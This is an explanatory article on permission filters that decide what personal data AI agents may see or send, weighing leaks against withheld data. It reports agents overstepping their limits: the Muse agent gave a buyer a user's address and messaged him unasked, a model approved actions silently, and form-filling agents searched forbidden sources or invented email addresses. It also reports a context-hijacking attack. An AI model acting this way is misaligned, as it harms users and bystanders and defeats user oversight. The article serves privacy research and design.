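# Permission filters for AI agents: weighing the cost of sharing too much against the cost of sharing too little

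## What does a permission filter decide, and how can it err?

A permission filter decides which of a person's or an organisation's data an AI agent may see or send. The filter can share each item, such as a document, an email or a single field in a web form, withhold it, or ask a person to decide. It errs when it shares an item it should have withheld or withholds one the task needed. A stricter filter usually leaks less but obstructs the task more, so whoever builds or configures it must decide how much obstruction to accept to prevent a leak.

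### What an agent does with data

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes how the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until it has finished the task. The agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Many agents also have a memory that lasts between sessions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to book a flight. The agent works out that it needs a travel-reservation tool, takes the dates from the request and the traveller's name and date of birth from memory, and may ask the user only for a card number.

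AI agents that act for users reached a mass audience in autumn 2026. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) gives the examples of Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can research, price and book a flight without supervision. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs to connect to a user's email, calendar, and financial, health and smart-home apps to work on their behalf.

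In companies, access tends to build up less deliberately. Microsoft's security guidance describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. When the workflow grows and the agent also needs to change things, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on. Connections add up too. If a company links one agent to its mail, documents, support tickets and source code, each link may seem harmless when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent combine data from all four.

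Lahjouji and Colaco explain why checking only the final answer, which could be enough for a chatbot, is not enough for an agent. An agent's data passes through database queries, retrieved records, tool calls, notes in memory and messages to other agents, and any of these can expose it long before the agent answers. What the agent writes to memory in one session can also surface in another session with a different user.

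### Why older permission systems fit badly

Phones and computers have long asked people for permission, some of them at installation, with a list of what the app will need. This works only if someone can write the list in advance. An agent decides what to do while it runs, based on the request and on what its tools return, so, as Wu and colleagues argue, nobody may know beforehand which data a request will require. Booking a flight, for example, may require a passport number if the flight is international but not if it is domestic. Granting access to everything at the start avoids this problem, but it exposes every item of data to every task.

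Other systems ask the user for permission at the moment of use. This is tolerable on a phone because an app uses only a few resources, such as the user's location. But an agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and prompting the user for each one would defeat the purpose of automating the task. People overwhelmed by prompts also grant too much access, a problem known as approval fatigue.

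Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined how five commercial agents handled permissions in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, let them set no permissions for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, a language model sometimes approved actions without telling the user, including the creation of an email draft in one case. These products change quickly, so some of these details may be out of date. Users had to choose between constant prompts and automatic approval that they could not inspect and, in some cases, could not switch off. A permission filter that decides most items itself and asks the user about a few is a compromise between the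 two.

### Before the agent reads, or before it sends

A filter can sit between the user's data and the agent and control what the agent may see. *AirGapAgent*, a design that Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues published in 2024, does this with two language models. One, the minimiser, receives the user's task and the full store of personal data and selects the items the task needs. The other talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. The user states the task before the conversation begins, so nothing the outside party writes can influence the selection. If the conversation moves to a different purpose, the change must be referred to the user. The design builds data minimisation, the principle of using or disclosing no more data than the purpose needs, into the agent's structure.

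A filter can also stand between the agent and the outside world, where it controls what a third party receives. In *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), the agent may see a great deal and drafts its tool calls as usual. The filter then splits each draft into single values and checks where each value came from, whether the task warrants it and whether this recipient should have it. Fixed rules use the results to mark each value "keep", "ask" or "hide", and only those marked "keep" are sent immediately. Muse has a filter in the same position. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the person for permission when needed.

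The difference between the two positions matters because an item the agent has seen is not yet a leak. If an assistant reads a medical letter and makes no use of it, no outsider has learned anything. But once the assistant has read the letter, only its own judgement and any filter at the exit can prevent a leak. The assistant could leak the letter unintentionally when filling in a form. Fu and Fu cite Shayesteh and Wilson, who found that 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem had at least one loosely defined free-text field, such as "notes" or "context". An agent can fill such a field with any information it has, and the call will still be valid.

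Private data can also leak because someone is trying to get it. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested what they call context hijacking, in which the outside party words a question to make disclosure seem appropriate. One version claims there is an alien invasion and asks for the data in order to save Earth. A single question of this kind reduced the share of private data protected by an agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%. With the minimiser in place, the agent protected 97%, because it could not reveal data it had never received. The same reason applies to current models, although the percentages will not carry over to them because Gemini Ultra is old.

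A user may also regard the agent's provider as an outsider. Agents that run in the cloud send what they read to their provider's servers, so for a user who does not trust the provider, data is disclosed as soon as the agent reads it, and a filter that only checks what the agent shares afterwards acts too late. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warned in Fortune that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only one guards against the provider itself.

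A filter in front of the agent has to predict at the start what the task will need, which is a smaller version of the problem with installation-time permissions. A filter at the exit can evaluate a specific transfer, with a known recipient and form field, but it is also the last chance to withhold the data. ArguShield cannot retract a value after release, and it does not cover final answers, shared memory or messages between agents. A filter at the first exit also does not control what happens to the data afterwards. Kochar and colleagues trace a trip booking in which the user's name and dates pass from the user's own agent to a travel agent, and from there to a hotel agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first agent in the chain.

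An incident from late September 2026 shows why a system may need to filter both what an agent sees and what it sends. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) that, without Robb's knowledge, the agent agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. When Sood wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. An agent that arranges a pickup has good reason to see the seller's address, so a filter on what Muse could see would probably have let the address through. The failure was that Muse sent it to this buyer without asking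 Robb. If the Sentinel works as Meta describes, it must have approved the message.

### Four outcomes, and a clinic appointment

Suppose a person asks an assistant to book a routine appointment at a clinic. The assistant can access the person's calendar, home address, insurance number, and an old email that mentions a relative's diagnosis. The clinic's booking form requires a time and an insurance number, and has an optional address field and a free-text box for notes.

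Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a standard for deciding which items the clinic should receive. It holds that privacy means information flowing in line with the norms of its context. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. By the ordinary norms of a clinic visit, the insurance number belongs on the form and the relative's diagnosis does not. The filter can share or withhold each item, so there are four possible outcomes.

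| | The filter shares the item | The filter withholds the item |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinic should have it** | Rightly shared: the insurance number arrives and the booking goes through | Wrongly withheld: the filter blocks the insurance number and the booking fails |
| **The clinic should not have it** | Wrongly shared: the relative's diagnosis ends up in the notes box | Rightly withheld: the diagnosis stays in the email |

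A filter that sorted items by sensitivity alone would get this wrong, because it would withhold the sensitive insurance number that the clinic needs and share a harmless calendar entry about dinner with friends that the clinic has no reason to see. Fu and Fu likewise note that a phone number or a medical note may be fine to share with one tool, need the user's confirmation for another and be inappropriate for a third. If the appointment were at a genetics clinic that takes a family history, the relative's diagnosis might well belong on the form.

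A filter can also err when the item it decides on is too large, as with the calendar. If it can only share or withhold the whole calendar, it must either show the clinic every entry or leave the assistant with no times to offer. A filter that can share free slots while withholding the entries avoids both errors.

The home address is harder to decide, since the clinic may want to post a letter and the patient may not want one. This is a case for human fallback, which means passing a decision to a person when the filter is unsure or the stakes are high. The filter withholds the address until the person answers. Answering takes time and attention, and the answer can still be wrong. Fu and Fu therefore count an unnecessary question as a separate kind of error.

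All four outcomes depend on what the filter should share, and people differ about that. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that blocks passport details from every website except those of recognised airlines. This rule would share too little for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too much for a traveller who never wants those details shared. Bagdasarian and colleagues include such differences in their tests by changing the correct answers to fit the instruction in force, which ranges from "share information that can help with the task" to something much narrower. A filter's error rate therefore always depends on the standard used to decide what it should share.

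The two errors also differ in how easily anyone notices them. A missing insurance number shows up at once as a failed booking. If the agent puts a diagnosis in the notes box, the appointment is still confirmed and the user sees no sign of trouble. The relative, who is the data subject (the person the data is about), may never hear of it. In Fu and Fu's tests, agents without a filter completed 96% of their tasks. On the everyday ones, they silently released about four fifths of the values they should have held back or asked about.

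### Two meanings of "false positive"

Companies faced a version of this problem well before they had agents. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in use or in transit and logs, warns about or blocks transfers that break a policy. Liu and Kuhn explained in *Data Loss Prevention* (2010) that companies needed such protection because a typical enterprise handled millions of emails and thousands of file transfers a day while holding data that customers and regulators expected it to protect.

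Research on data loss prevention (DLP) and research on agent permissions use "false positive" in opposite senses. In DLP, a positive is an alert. When Faiz, Arshad and colleagues (2020) write of a significant volume of false positives in *Predicting likelihood of legitimate data loss in email DLP*, they mean harmless messages that the software flagged and that an expert may have to review one by one. Wu and colleagues, who trained a model to predict people's permission decisions, define a positive as a permission granted, so their false positive is an item that the model would share against the user's wishes. Their best model has a false positive rate of about 15% when it decides every request. This means it would share about 15% of the items that users refused to share, whereas a DLP engineer would read the figure as the rate of needless alerts.

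The terms over-sharing and under-sharing avoid the confusion. Over-sharing means letting through an item the filter should have withheld. Under-sharing means withholding an item that was appropriate and useful for the task.

The leak cost, *L*, is the loss when an inappropriate item gets out, and the withholding cost, *W*, is the loss when an appropriate item is held back. The asking cost, *a*, is the time and attention a person spends on each question. How often the filter asks depends on its coverage, the share of decisions it makes by itself. How much asking helps depends on the catch rate, *h*, the share of inappropriate requests that a human reviewer refuses. A filter with zero coverage asks about everything, like the old prompt-by-prompt system, so it incurs *a* on every item and still lets through a share 1 − *h* of inappropriate requests.

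## How should a leak be weighed against a withheld item?

A permission filter should share an item when the expected harm of sharing it is lower than that of withholding it. A leak usually does far more harm than a missing item, so the filter should often withhold items that are probably harmless to share. If the filter can also ask a person, it should ask about items in a middle range of risk. This range is wider the more reliably the person refuses inappropriate requests, and if they rarely refuse them, the filter should not ask at all.

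### The sharing threshold

Let *p* be the probability that sharing an item would be inappropriate. If the filter shares the item, it causes a leak with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pL*. If it withholds the item, it has held back something appropriate with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Correct decisions cost nothing. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* < *W*/(*L* + *W*).

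Suppose a leak does 100 units of harm and wrongly withholding an item does 5. The filter should then withhold any item whose chance of being inappropriate to share is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. For example, it should withhold an item with a 10% chance of being inappropriate, even though the item is nine times as likely to be appropriate, because sharing it would do 10 units of harm on average and withholding it would do 4.5.

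*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, with the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 by annoying the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes 3.8%, but a $100 payment only above 15.5%. A permission filter also needs different thresholds for different items, because the costs of leaking and withholding vary. If leaking a phone number costs 10 units and wrongly withholding it costs 5, the filter can share the number when the probability of a leak is below 33%.

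The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *W*, so an organisation can set it by deciding how many failed bookings would be as bad as one leak, without giving either a monetary value (the next section covers how to estimate them). Anyone who picks a threshold by hand has implicitly chosen a ratio. A filter that shares whatever is "probably fine" has a threshold of 50%, which implies that a leak is no worse than a withheld item. A threshold of 10% implies that a leak is nine times as bad.

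### When asking is worth its cost

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) introduced the option to decline a decision into the theory of pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any kind of loss: a system should abstain when the expected loss of its best available decision exceeds the cost of abstaining. For a permission filter, abstaining means asking a person, at cost *a*.

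If the person always answers correctly, the only loss from asking is *a*. Asking is better than sharing when *pL* is more than *a*, and better than withholding when (1 − *p*)*W* is more than *a*, so it is the best choice when *p* is between *a*/*L* and 1 − *a*/*W*. With *a* = 1 in the example, the filter should share when *p* is below 1%, withhold when it is above 80%, and ask in between.

Doctors face a similar choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment, above the higher one the doctor should treat at once, and between them the doctor should order a test. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same idea to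 LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read incoming email and then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or drafted one without asking.

A human reviewer resembles an imperfect test. Suppose the reviewer refuses a share *h* of inappropriate requests and, for now, never refuses an appropriate one. Asking then costs *a* + (1 − *h*)*pL*, because the leaks that the reviewer misses still happen. It beats sharing when *p* is above *a*/(*hL*) and beats withholding when *p* is below (*W* − *a*)/(*W* + (1 − *h*)*L*). With the same costs as before, the thresholds are:

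| Catch rate (*h*) | Share if *p* is below | Withhold if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 27% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 21% or less | 4.8% | 4.8% (never ask) |

The upper threshold falls steeply even for a good reviewer. If an item is as likely to be inappropriate as not, withholding it leads to an average loss of 2.5 units. Asking a reviewer who misses one bad request in ten leads to an average loss of 6 units, 1 for the question and 5 for leaks. A filter that sends its riskiest items to a person can therefore do worse than one that withholds them.

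The 21% limit is calculated at the sharing threshold of 4.8%, where asking can help most. There, sharing and withholding both cost about 4.76 units. Asking costs 1 + (1 − *h*) × 4.76, which is less than 4.76 only if *h* is above 1/4.76, or 21%. In general, *h* must exceed *a*(*L* + *W*)/(*LW*). If the reviewer also refuses some appropriate requests, *h* minus the share of appropriate requests refused must exceed this limit. For example, a reviewer who refuses half of all requests at random catches half the bad ones but also refuses half the appropriate ones, so the difference is zero and asking has no benefit. A later section reports measured catch rates.

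### Calibrated probabilities

All these thresholds depend on *p* being accurate. A filter's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the items it rates at 5% really are inappropriate. Suppose the filter rates a group of items at 3% when 10% are inappropriate. It shares them all, at an average cost of 10 units each, when withholding them would have cost 4.5. The opposite mistake adds less cost in this example. If the filter rates items at 10% when only 2% are inappropriate, it withholds them at an average cost of 4.9 units each, when sharing them would have cost 2.

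An obvious way to estimate *p* is to ask a language model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions such as trivia, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For guesses of a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34% and their chance of being right was 9.6%. Newer models may do better, and none of the questions concerned permissions. But a filter with the same pattern would be least reliable on unclear items, where a good estimate matters most. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in strong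 commercial models and advises researchers not to select data by a threshold on raw model confidence.

Applying the cost rule to bad probabilities can be worse than ignoring costs. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris, 2008) compares the average cost of decisions with and without the rule for several models trained to detect network attacks. The rule lowered the cost slightly for one model, from 0.254 to 0.242, but raised it from 0.38 to 0.54 for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every feature as independent. The researchers suspect that the independence assumption caused the increase.

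Elkan notes that naive Bayes tends to rank cases in the right order even when its probabilities are too extreme. The remedy is to try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors. Belani (2009), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, did this with a model trained on Wikipedia edits. The threshold found by trial was consistently higher than the one from the formula and gave a lower loss. The same applies to a filter that can ask. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A trial needs past decisions that somebody has labelled correctly. It needs many of them when the threshold is near 5%, because only a few in every hundred items near the threshold will be inappropriate.

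There is good reason to apply the threshold in ordinary code instead of telling the model the penalty for a leak and letting it decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the second approach, though with exam questions rather than sharing decisions. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost a stated penalty for a wrong one and scored zero if it abstained. With a penalty of 20, it should answer only when it is at least 95.2% sure, which is the 4.8% threshold expressed as the chance of being right. The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. When the researchers applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's stated confidence, scores on the hardest exam improved for all ten models listed. But this does not correct overconfident estimates, and the scores stayed below the zero that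 a model would have received for never answering.

### Costs on one scale

The sharing threshold requires *L* and *W* in the same unit, and the decision to ask requires *a* in that unit too. Elkan notes that the unit can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but every cost must be measured from the same starting point. A designer could easily count a booking twice by crediting sharing with 5 units for completing it and also charging withholding 5 units for failing to. This turns *W* into 10 and nearly doubles the threshold, to 9.1%. Elkan found a related mistake in a published set of bank loan data, which counted the lost profit from turning away a good customer as a cost but left out the profit from lending to one.

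Leaks and questions to staff often have no natural common unit. Nobody knows, for example, how many minutes of an employee's attention equal one customer's leaked diagnosis. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to design a system without assigning a loss to each question. The designer can cap the average loss on the decisions the system makes by itself and maximise the share of decisions it makes that way, or fix that share and minimise the average loss. They prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as assigning a loss to each question would: the system acts when its expected loss is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. A company could decide, for example, that its staff will answer 20 questions a day and have the filter ask about the 20 items with the highest expected loss.

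The company still has to decide how bad a leak is compared with a withheld item, because the expected loss depends on both. The proof also doesn't account for reviewer mistakes. If the reviewer can be wrong, the filter should pick the 20 items on which asking reduces the expected loss most, and the table above shows that these are often not the riskiest ones.

### Items that reveal more together

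Applying the rule to one item at a time assumes that the losses from separate decisions can be added together. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, explain why they often cannot. Learning a web user's gender halves the number of people the user could be. This hardly matters when there are a billion candidates, but it may identify the person when there are only two. Each further item tends to improve the service less and reduce privacy more. Krause and Horvitz therefore score whole sets of items by usefulness minus weighted loss of privacy. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but their efficient method guarantees at least about a third of the best possible score.

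The problem gets worse when several agents hold different pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent knows customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Each will answer a harmless-looking question, but together the answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

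Patil and colleagues gave an attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, which makes their results close to a worst case. Agents running on two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries when they reasoned step by step. When they also had to estimate what the questioner already knew and could deduce, they blocked 89% to 97%, but they under-shared more, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from roughly 65% to 76% down to 53% to 62%. When the agents instead pooled their records of past queries and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive queries and succeeded on 66% to 70% of legitimate tasks.

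A filter can still follow the cost rule by estimating *p* given everything the recipient already has. Suppose an employee's job title and home town each carry a 2% risk when sent alone, but together have a 30% chance of exposing the employee as the source of a complaint. A filter that judges each item separately sends both, while one that tracks what it has already sent withholds the second. Tracking is better, but the filter may have sent the less useful item first, and it cannot account for what the recipient has learned elsewhere. Withholding one item can also make another useless. If a clinic needs both an insurance number and a date of birth, sending only one takes a risk for no benefit.

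A single message can also reveal a fact without stating it. Lahjouji and Colaco call this inference and distinguish it from composition, which takes two or more disclosures. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models write routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for users whose stored records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. A second model, which saw only the request and the reply, could still guess it in 16% to 25% of cases. That figure allows three guesses and counts a case if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away. It leaves out the rate of correct guesses when the records held nothing sensitive.

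In one example, the assistant asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The coordinator could infer diabetes from these requests, but a filter that looks for the word "diabetes" would pass the message. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would have met the need. To catch such cases, the filter has to check the whole message, not just the fields that went into it.

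### Disclosures that no convenience outweighs

The main objection to the rule is that some disclosures are wrongs, and a wrong should not be weighed against convenience at all. In the running example, the filter shares items with a 4% risk, so using it means knowingly accepting one inappropriate disclosure in every 25 such items. If that one is a relative's diagnosis, the 24 bookings that went smoothly don't justify it to the relative, who gained nothing from them. The rule weighs *L* against *W* without regard to who bears each, and as long as *L* is finite, a large enough *W* will always justify the disclosure.

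A disclosure may also be wrong without doing measurable harm. Lahjouji and Colaco explain that sending data to the wrong recipient or against a person's consent can violate privacy even if it leaks no information in the technical sense. A filter whose *L* covers only harm would give such a disclosure almost no weight.

Making *L* infinite does not solve this. The threshold falls to zero, so the filter may share an item only if there is no chance that sharing is inappropriate, and there is always some chance. It would withhold the insurance number from the clinic along with the diagnosis. It could not even ask a person, because asking any reviewer who might make a mistake would also have an infinite expected loss.

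A better reply is to add fixed prohibitions to the rule. The filter first checks a list of transfers it must never make, such as sending a password to another person or a relative's medical details to a shop, and then weighs only the remaining transfers. Krause and Horvitz describe a version of this in which the system maximises usefulness under a hard limit on how much privacy the user loses. For instance, the limit could be that the shared items must never narrow the user down to fewer than a set number of people.

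Their survey of 1,451 people, distributed within Microsoft, gives some support to both sides. Respondents said how much better a search engine would have to be before they would share information of a given sensitivity, and they could answer "never". For every personal attribute in the survey, such as age, occupation or marital status, more than half said they would share it if doing so doubled search performance. That suggests most people accept a trade-off between privacy and usefulness for everyday data. But respondents were told that the search engine would use the information for one query and then discard it, which is true of few agents.

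Even with a prohibition, the filter still has to judge how likely it is that a given transfer is forbidden. A ban on sharing health data clearly covers a medical letter, but it is unclear whether it covers a request for a low-sodium meal, which Huang and colleagues list as a clue to high blood pressure. Unlike a very high *L*, a prohibition applies however large *W* becomes. This protects the relative when sharing would be convenient for the user, but it can also do harm. If a hospital needs an unconscious patient's medical history, *W* may be far larger than *L*, yet a ban without exceptions would still block the disclosure.

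The list of prohibitions should therefore be short, and each entry should name both the type of data and the recipient, so that "never send medical records to a retailer" does not also block sending them to a hospital. Exceptions should require an emergency defined in advance or the data subject's consent. If the user's convenience could also justify an exception, the filter would go back to weighing the harm of a leak against the benefit of sharing.

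## What does each kind of error cost?

The harm from a leak depends mainly on who receives the item, how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo the damage. Withholding an item usually makes a task fail and wastes a few minutes of the user's time. But it can also lead an agent to invent data or take it from a more sensitive source, and in an emergency it can lead to deaths. Organisations record leaks more reliably than withheld items, so they probably underestimate *W*.

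### What makes a leak costly

Sharing a sensitive item does harm only if a recipient can act on it or thinks differently of the person it concerns. A diagnosis is unlikely to harm a patient when it reaches a clinic's receptionist, who sees diagnoses every day and has a duty of confidentiality. But the patient could lose a promotion if their employer learns of it.

The first recipient may also pass the item on, so *L* is roughly the harm the item does where it first arrives, plus the chance that it is passed on multiplied by the extra harm that would do. Suppose a diagnosis does 20 units of harm in the clinic's notes box and has a 5% chance of reaching an insurer, where it would do another 1,600. Then *L* is 20 + (0.05 × 1,600) = 100 units, and 80 of those come from the insurer getting the diagnosis, which will probably never happen. When a filter controls what the agent may see, the first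 recipient is the agent, so nearly all of *L* comes from the chance that the agent passes the item on.

Private information can leak through a series of steps even when no one breaks a rule and each step looks fine on its own. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who, under national law, may withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

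Harm also grows with the number of people affected. Sharing a spreadsheet of 500 patients does roughly 500 times the harm of sharing one patient's row, if each patient is as easy to identify in the full list as alone.

It is harder to estimate what an item reveals in combination with others, because this can change after the agent stores the item. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and mentions a booking code in another session. Later the agent sees a public directory entry that links the code to a counselling programme at a named clinic. The three records show where and when the user attends counselling only when they are combined.

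The researchers built 288 invented cases of this kind and gave agents with six different memory systems an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact. The agents had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, they still stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that wrote these answers, is small, and larger models may do better or worse. But a filter that estimates *L* for the appointment date on the day the agent stores it will underestimate *L*, whichever model the agent uses.

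### Why breach-cost figures are a poor guide

The best-known figures for the cost of a leak come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that had one between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the study, gives an average of $192 per customer record and $196 per intellectual property record. It also notes that IBM sells the kind of security products that the findings favour.

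The $192 average for one customer's data measures only what a leak costs the organisation. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) lists the components, which include investigations, notifications, legal expenses, fines and lost customers. If a relative loses a job over a leaked diagnosis, the lost wages count towards the average only if the organisation compensates the relative.

The figure also comes from much larger events than a filter's typical mistake, so it doesn't work for a single item. The breaches in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, and much of the cost of such a breach does not depend on its size. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* cites a formula that researchers fitted to Ponemon's data for 2014, which predicts a loss of $2,862,000 plus $103 per record. That is about $132 per record for a breach of 100,000 records and about $389 per record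 for a breach of 10,000. The formula doesn't work for a single item either, because it predicts a loss of $2.86 million for one record, and no company hires forensic investigators over one field in a web form.

The average cost per record predicts losses badly, even for breaches of the size that the study covers. In *Exaggeration per record*, the Cyentia Institute, which analyses data on security incidents, tested the average on past incidents in that range. An estimate based on it has about a 74% chance of being wrong by 100% or more, and about a 37% chance of being wrong by 1,000% or more. Because losses vary so widely, the institute prefers to report a median together with a figure for extreme losses.

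Breach studies are more useful for estimating what a company would lose if its agent exposed a whole customer database. For single items, only the ratio of *L* to *W* matters. Staff can sort items into a few classes by type and recipient, then judge how many failed bookings they would accept to prevent one leak in each class. Patients should also have a say, because staff may not know how much a leak would hurt a patient.

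### What withholding costs

When a clinic booking fails because the filter blocked an insurance number, the user has to work out what was missing and either release the number or book by phone. Any delay also harms the user if the appointment is urgent or the free slots are running out.

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a form requires an item the user has not supplied. Agents running on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, filled in forms for a job application, a product return, a trip and a medical intake. Each agent had a summary of the data it was meant to use but could also reach more sensitive sources, such as account pages and stored documents. The researchers compared how agents behaved with a complete summary and with one that lacked one required item. The form encouraged agents to add optional details in both conditions.

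The agents finished 59% of the tasks correctly with the complete summary and 41% with one item missing. If a user needs ten minutes to do a failed task by hand, the 18 extra failures in every 100 tasks take the user three hours, so *W* is about 1.8 minutes per withheld item. This estimate includes only the user's time.

Trying again would often not have helped. In the job application, where the email address was missing, three of the six models invented one in all ten attempts. The researchers' checks caught the false addresses, but an employer's form might well have accepted them, and the applicant would never have received a reply. Withholding information can therefore cause a failure that looks like a success. The researchers suggest that models guess when the missing item has a predictable format, as an email address does, and are more likely to search elsewhere for an order number or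 an insurance ID.

When an agent has too little information, searching for the rest can lead it to share too much. An agent looking for an order number opens account pages that the user never meant it to use, reads other sensitive data there, and may then put some of it in the form. About 47% of the correctly finished tasks included a leak when the agent had the complete summary, compared with about 75% when one item was missing. Some of the leaked data belonged to referees, travelling companions and relatives, who had no part in the task.

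A designer should count these extra leaks as part of *W*. If withholding an item raises the chance of a 100-unit leak by ten percentage points, it adds 10 units to *W*, twice the 5-unit loss from the failed task in the running example.

This effect has limits. When booking a trip, several models leaked more with the complete summary than with the incomplete one. Based on the logs, the researchers think these models no longer had to handle a missing item and instead did what the form encouraged. The researchers' standard is also strict, because it treats every optional field as off limits, while some users would be happy to give a travel company a backup contact. Newer models may behave differently.

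More importantly, the agents could search elsewhere only because they had access to other sources. If a filter controls all of an agent's sources, the agent has to fail, ask or invent something. Instructions were a weaker barrier than such a filter. The researchers told agents which sources they could use and to leave unavailable fields blank. This raised the share of tasks finished without a leak from 10% to 23%, but agents then finished only about 30% of tasks, with or without a leak. In the travel task, two models put placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields.

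A separate check just before submission removed over 96% of the leaks without lowering the success rate, but it could not fix tasks that had failed because the item was missing. Supplying the item helped more. With a complete summary and no pressure from the form to give extra details, agents finished 83% of tasks and leaked nothing.

### When people go around the filter

A strict filter may also lead employees to use tools their company has not approved. If the approved assistant cannot open a customer file, an employee may paste the file into a consumer chatbot, where the company has neither a filter nor a log.

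Incidents involving unapproved AI have become much more common in IBM's study. The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), puts the share at 43%, up from 20% a year earlier, and the average cost at $5.39 million. Emerging Europe reports that 49% of these incidents led to the loss or compromise of data. Each year's study covers a different set of organisations, so the change in sample could explain part of the rise.

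These figures do not show why staff used the tools. Some may have wanted a better model, and others may have had no approved tool at all, so a company cannot attribute the whole cost to its filter. It could learn more by comparing teams that have strict settings with teams that have lenient ones. If unapproved use rises when the filter becomes stricter, some of the leaks the filter appears to prevent are happening through unapproved tools instead.

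### Which errors can be undone

People often argue for strict filters because a leak is permanent, while a filter can always release a withheld item later. This is mostly true for a routine booking. The user can supply the insurance number ten minutes later and lose little, but nobody can make the clinic's staff forget the relative's diagnosis. As Yang and colleagues note, deleting the agent's records does not retract what a recipient has learned.

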